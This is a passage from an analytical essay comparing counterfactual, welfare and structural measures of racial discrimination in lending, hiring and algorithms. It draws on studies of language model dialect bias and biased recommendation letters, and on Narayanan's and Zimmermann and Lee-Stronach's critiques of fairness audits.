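Σ P(*x*) × [*d*(*x*)*V*₁(*x*) + (1 − *d*(*x*))*V*₀(*x*)],

where P(*x*) is the share of applicants of that type. The values can give more weight to improvements for people who are badly off.

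Suppose that repaying a loan lets a poor family double its wealth, while defaulting halves it. If we count doubling as a gain of one unit and halving as a loss of one, a family with a 0.55 chance of repaying gains 0.1 units on average. The lender would refuse this loan because it loses $125 on average. Kasy's measure supports making the loan, unless we also give the lender's profits enough weight that its loss outweighs the family's gain. But a family with a 0.4 chance of repaying loses 0.2 units on average, so the loan would hurt both the family and the lender. On these figures, the measure supports a lower threshold for poor families in either group, but not closing the whole gap between groups A and B by making riskier loans.

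Kasy also proves that a firm close to maximum profit must come close to satisfying several standard fairness measures, including equal error rates. The lender that foresaw every default is the extreme case. If it made two mistakes among its 200 applicants, approval rates among good borrowers could differ between the groups by at most about 4 points. It would still approve more people from group A. Kasy infers that if firms predict well and maximize profits, biased algorithms are probably not a central cause of racial inequality. This is a demanding condition, and he lists several reasons why firms may not meet it, including small samples and records that measure the wrong thing.

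The method requires information that lenders often lack. A lender that rejects everyone below a fixed threshold never sees how a loan would have affected them. To find out, it would have to approve some of them at random or use evidence from a lender with different rules. Someone also has to choose the measure of welfare and decide how much more a dollar matters to a poor family than to a rich one. Kasy is open about these choices and thinks they are the questions policymakers should be discussing.

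### The same rule in two markets

Kasy still evaluates what people receive. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that equality is mainly about how people stand in relation to one another, and that its aim is to end oppression. In *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, Fish and Stark (2022) use game theory to show how fairness measures can miss this *relational equality*.

In their model, a firm offers a candidate a wage between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, the firm's payoff is 2 minus the wage and the candidate's is the wage minus 1. A wage below 1 therefore leaves the candidate worse off than is acceptable in the model. If the candidate refuses, both look elsewhere in the market.

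Suppose the market would pay this candidate 1.5, but the firm and the candidate both believe it would pay only 0.5. The firm offers 0.5 and the candidate accepts, with a payoff of −0.5. Neither finds out that they were wrong, because the candidate never tests the market. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs.

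Now suppose the firm and the candidate both know the true market wage. If the firm makes the same offer of 0.5, the candidate turns it down and earns 1.5 elsewhere. The firm's rule is identical in the two cases, so a measure computed only from the rule gives the same result for both. Fish and Stark call an outcome *blatantly unfair* if one person ends up with a payoff of zero or less even though both sides would have gained in another equilibrium.

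A firm can provably satisfy statistical parity, equal error rates or counterfactual fairness and still produce a blatantly unfair outcome. The simplest way is to offer everyone 0.5. Race makes no difference to the offer, the firm dislikes nobody and all the candidates are equally productive, so economists would find neither taste-based nor statistical discrimination.

The proof shows that such outcomes are possible, not that they are common. The definition does not refer to race, so it applies to a kind of exploitation that anyone could suffer. If only Black candidates expected bad offers and received them, an ordinary wage comparison would reveal the gap. The model is most useful for explaining how that gap could outlast the prejudice that started it. It also makes blame harder to assign, because the firm's low offer would not have harmed a candidate who knew what other firms would pay.

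### Names and dialects in language models

Researchers who audit language models often copy the résumé experiment by giving a model the same application under different names and comparing its ratings. This is much cheaper than sending applications to employers, and a researcher can repeat it thousands of times. But a model might also infer race from signs other than names.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues varied dialect instead. They gave language models passages in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the speakers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. The same kind of model gave much more favourable answers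 when asked explicitly about Black people. Training with human feedback improved the explicit answers but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it recommends an interview for 40% of cover letters in standard English and 30% of equivalent letters in African American English, whatever name is at the top. Swapping the names would reveal no gap, but changing the dialect would reveal a gap of 10 percentage points. If a developer then trained the model to rate applicants with Black-sounding names more highly to make up for the dialect penalty, it would fail the name test, although Black and white applicants might do equally well overall. The correction would help Black applicants who wrote in standard English and disadvantage white applicants who did the same.

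Whether the dialect test measures racial discrimination depends on whether dialect is part of race, as a thick view of race allows, or only a proxy for it. An employer might also argue that a job requires standard English. That defence would be stronger for a copy editor's job than for a warehouse worker's, and it would not apply in a criminal trial.

These questions still apply to newer models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) links alignment, the training meant to make models act on human values, to a larger role for all three traits in hiring decisions. A larger role for race could mean a penalty for Black applicants or a preference for them, so an auditor needs to report the direction of the effect as well as its size.

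Language models can also pass a bias on to people. In their second experiment, Bohren and colleagues gave a model identical résumés under male and female names and asked it to write recommendation letters. The letters differed in familiar ways. The model wrote that one man "independently spearheaded projects", while a woman "reliably developed and maintained software applications". The researchers then showed 296 hiring managers three kinds of application for technical and scientific jobs.

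| Name on the application | Letter | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Male | Written for a man | Starting point |
| Female | The same letter, with the name and pronouns changed | Reveals direct discrimination |
| Female | Written for a woman | Reveals total discrimination |

When the letters were the same, the managers treated men and women about equally. When each woman had the letter the model wrote for a woman, the managers rated women's chances of being hired lower by 29% of a standard deviation and their expected wages lower by 31%. Almost all of the gap came from the letters. An auditor who swapped names only on the finished letters would have cleared the managers but missed this problem, which swapping names before the model wrote the letters would have revealed.

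### Harms that remain when race makes no difference

Moving the test to an earlier stage does not always work, because some people change their behaviour before anyone has made a decision about them. In another experiment from the earlier version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues randomly divided participants into two groups, and two companies paid them according to a rough measure of effort. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Members of that group expected this and put in less effort, so they also earned less from the second company, which treated both groups alike. An audit of the second company would find no unequal treatment, and a researcher using counterfactual fairness could find the gap in earnings only by including the first company in the causal model.

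The choice of what to predict can do similar damage. Kasy cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that health providers used to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted future medical costs, which depend partly on how much treatment patients' income and insurance allow them to get. Black patients received lower risk scores than white patients who were equally sick. Changing a patient's recorded race while leaving the costs alone might not have changed the score, and the program might even have predicted costs accurately for both groups. To find the problem, someone had to compare the scores with patients' health and ask why the program was predicting costs.

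A more elaborate causal model could record both of these harms, because race affects some step in the process that leads to each. No such model can detect a harmful policy that treats every race equally badly. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether courts' use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Judges who detain people before trial because of a risk score are locking them up for crimes they have not committed. Some people think this fails to respect defendants as responsible agents, whatever their race.

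Narayanan describes a way of studying such a policy without comparing groups. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. Other survey questions might produce different answers, but a court could not have learned any of this by checking whether its errors were equal across races.

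Narayanan makes the same argument about hiring software. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind an applicant in a video, or glasses to the applicant's face, the program Retorio gave the same performance a much higher score. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but a program that scored people at random would pass many tests for racial bias. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. Employers use these tools mainly for shop and call-centre jobs, so poorer people bear most of the indignity of performing for software, and auditing one tool at a time will not reveal this pattern either.

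A defender of the counterfactual account can reply that a test for racial discrimination is not supposed to detect every injustice. This is a good defence of the test, but not of a company that presents a passed bias audit as proof that its software treats people fairly. Narayanan credits the fairness movement with some real successes. For example, public pressure led British police to change a risk tool that may have flagged too many people from poor areas. He thinks people should use fairness measures to diagnose problems, rather than as constraints that a system has only to satisfy.

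### Wrongs that disappear in a total

Measures of systemic discrimination and welfare have the opposite weakness, because they describe groups and markets rather than individuals. A woman in group B might be one of 60 members with a 0.4 chance of repaying. Earlier exclusion explains why 30 of them are in that position, but the totals don't show whether she is one of the 30. If she sued the lender, the figures would support no more than an even chance that discrimination had lowered her score. She would need evidence about her own life, such as an employer's refusal to promote her.

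A clear individual wrong may also be too small to show up in a measure of racial inequality across the whole market. If a loan officer rejects one of the 40 good applicants in group B because he dislikes her race, the approval rate falls only from 40% to 39%. On Kasy's measure, a good loan to another poor family could fully offset her loss, though few people would think that this settled her complaint.

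Deliberate bias can disappear from a total when another bias offsets it. Bohren and colleagues imagine a nurse who takes notes on patients' family history of cancer and a doctor who uses the notes to decide whom to screen. The nurse describes Black patients' histories in less serious language. The doctor partly suspects this and recommends screening more often for Black patients than for white patients with the same notes. Comparing patients with the same notes shows discrimination against white patients, but comparing patients who told the nurse the same things shows a small bias against Black patients.

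If the doctor had corrected for the notes perfectly, the second researcher would have found no gap, and we might praise the doctor for that. But the total would look the same if the doctor had never thought about the notes and simply disliked white patients. To tell a correction from a prejudice, a researcher has to study the doctor's decisions separately and ask what the doctor knew.

Pooling decisions creates the same danger on a larger scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines data from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants to many employers. US guidance treats a difference in selection rates as a sign of adverse impact if it is large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. The paper argues that researchers should apply this standard to each position separately. As with the departments at Berkeley, opposite biases in two positions can cancel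 out in the combined figures, even though applicants still face the bias in the position they apply for.

Totals also don't establish who is responsible for correcting a disparity. In 2016 reporters found that white residents in the areas they studied were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the choice was unjust because it perpetuated inequalities that segregation had created in where people live and shop. But he doubts that scholars can determine how much of the country's past injustice one company has to repair. He would leave that to democratic politics, and warns that technical fixes will meet fierce resistance if the public hasn't accepted the values behind them.

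This argument is more persuasive about delivery zones than about some other things a structural measure can reveal. In the car industry study, the researchers could identify the employers who turned away inexperienced Black applicants, and a regulator could act against those employers under existing law. It is harder to say what an employer in the second round owes to applicants who lack experience because of those earlier rejections. Democratic politics is also an uncertain remedy for a minority that the majority has treated badly, and courts exist partly for such cases.

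### Advice for the person who has to decide

Loan officers have to make decisions while these disputes continue. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) advise people who rely on algorithms in an unjust society. They start from the principle that justice requires treating like cases alike, and ask which cases are really alike.

In an example from Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, a mortgage program gives the same bad score to four people who are equally likely to default. One is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Two are a couple in a once redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway. The fourth has had none of these disadvantages. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this can be unfair even if every score is accurate, because the program ignores a morally relevant difference in how the applicants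 came to be risky. Hiding applicants' race would not help, since the lender would then find it harder to see which of them injustice had affected.

They use the term *doxastic negligence* ("doxastic" means "concerning belief") for deciding how to treat someone purely on the basis of an algorithm's output. A careful loan officer would ask whether there are options besides approval and refusal, such as a different interest rate or a referral to social services. She would also ask how much a refusal would harm this applicant compared with others, and whether her own biases or missing information might be distorting her judgement. If she is reasonably sure that injustice has held the applicant back in a relevant way, she should offer better terms. If she can't tell, she should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while she finds out more.

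This seems to risk leaving lenders unable to act, because injustice affects nearly every loan. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that there is little value in making unjust decisions quickly, and that lenders can still act while suspending judgement. A lender can approve more loans to disadvantaged people, or make its refusals easy to revise.

Their advice works best when the score might be wrong, because further inquiry could then reveal a good borrower. It helps less when the score is right, because a borrower with a 0.4 chance of repaying will probably default, however unjust the reasons for the risk. That borrower may need a grant, cheaper childcare or a smaller loan, and a private lender is badly placed to provide most of these. The advice also gives loan officers a lot of discretion, which people have often used to favour applicants like themselves. A lender that followed it would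 need to check its officers' decisions for direct discrimination, which the counterfactual tests are good at detecting.

### When the two kinds of measure disagree

The practical argument for using both kinds of measure is strong. Together they can show whether a gap arises in the lender's decision or earlier, and they make it harder for a company to cite only the more flattering result. Some apparent disagreements also disappear once researchers say where their comparisons start.

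A lender that uses both measures still has to decide what to do when they conflict. Suppose it closes the 30-point gap by approving 30 of the people in group B who have a 0.4 chance of repaying. Approval rates are now 70% in both groups, so the total gap is zero. But the lender approves half of the people in group B with that chance and nobody in group A with the same chance, so direct discrimination among these applicants has risen from zero to 50 points. More measures would only describe the trade-off in more detail. Someone who thinks wrongful discrimination means treating equally risky people differently by race will call the new policy discriminatory, while a structural theorist may call it a partial repair.

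The conflict is much smaller at the hiring stage, where the exclusion happened. Under the earlier assumptions, if employers stopped turning away members of group B, the next 100 applicants from that group would have the same prospects as group A. The lender could then apply one threshold to everyone and approve 70% of each group, and neither kind of measure would show a gap. People who disagree about what discrimination is can therefore agree on preventing the earlier exclusion, though they still have to argue about what anyone owes the 30 people it has already harmed.
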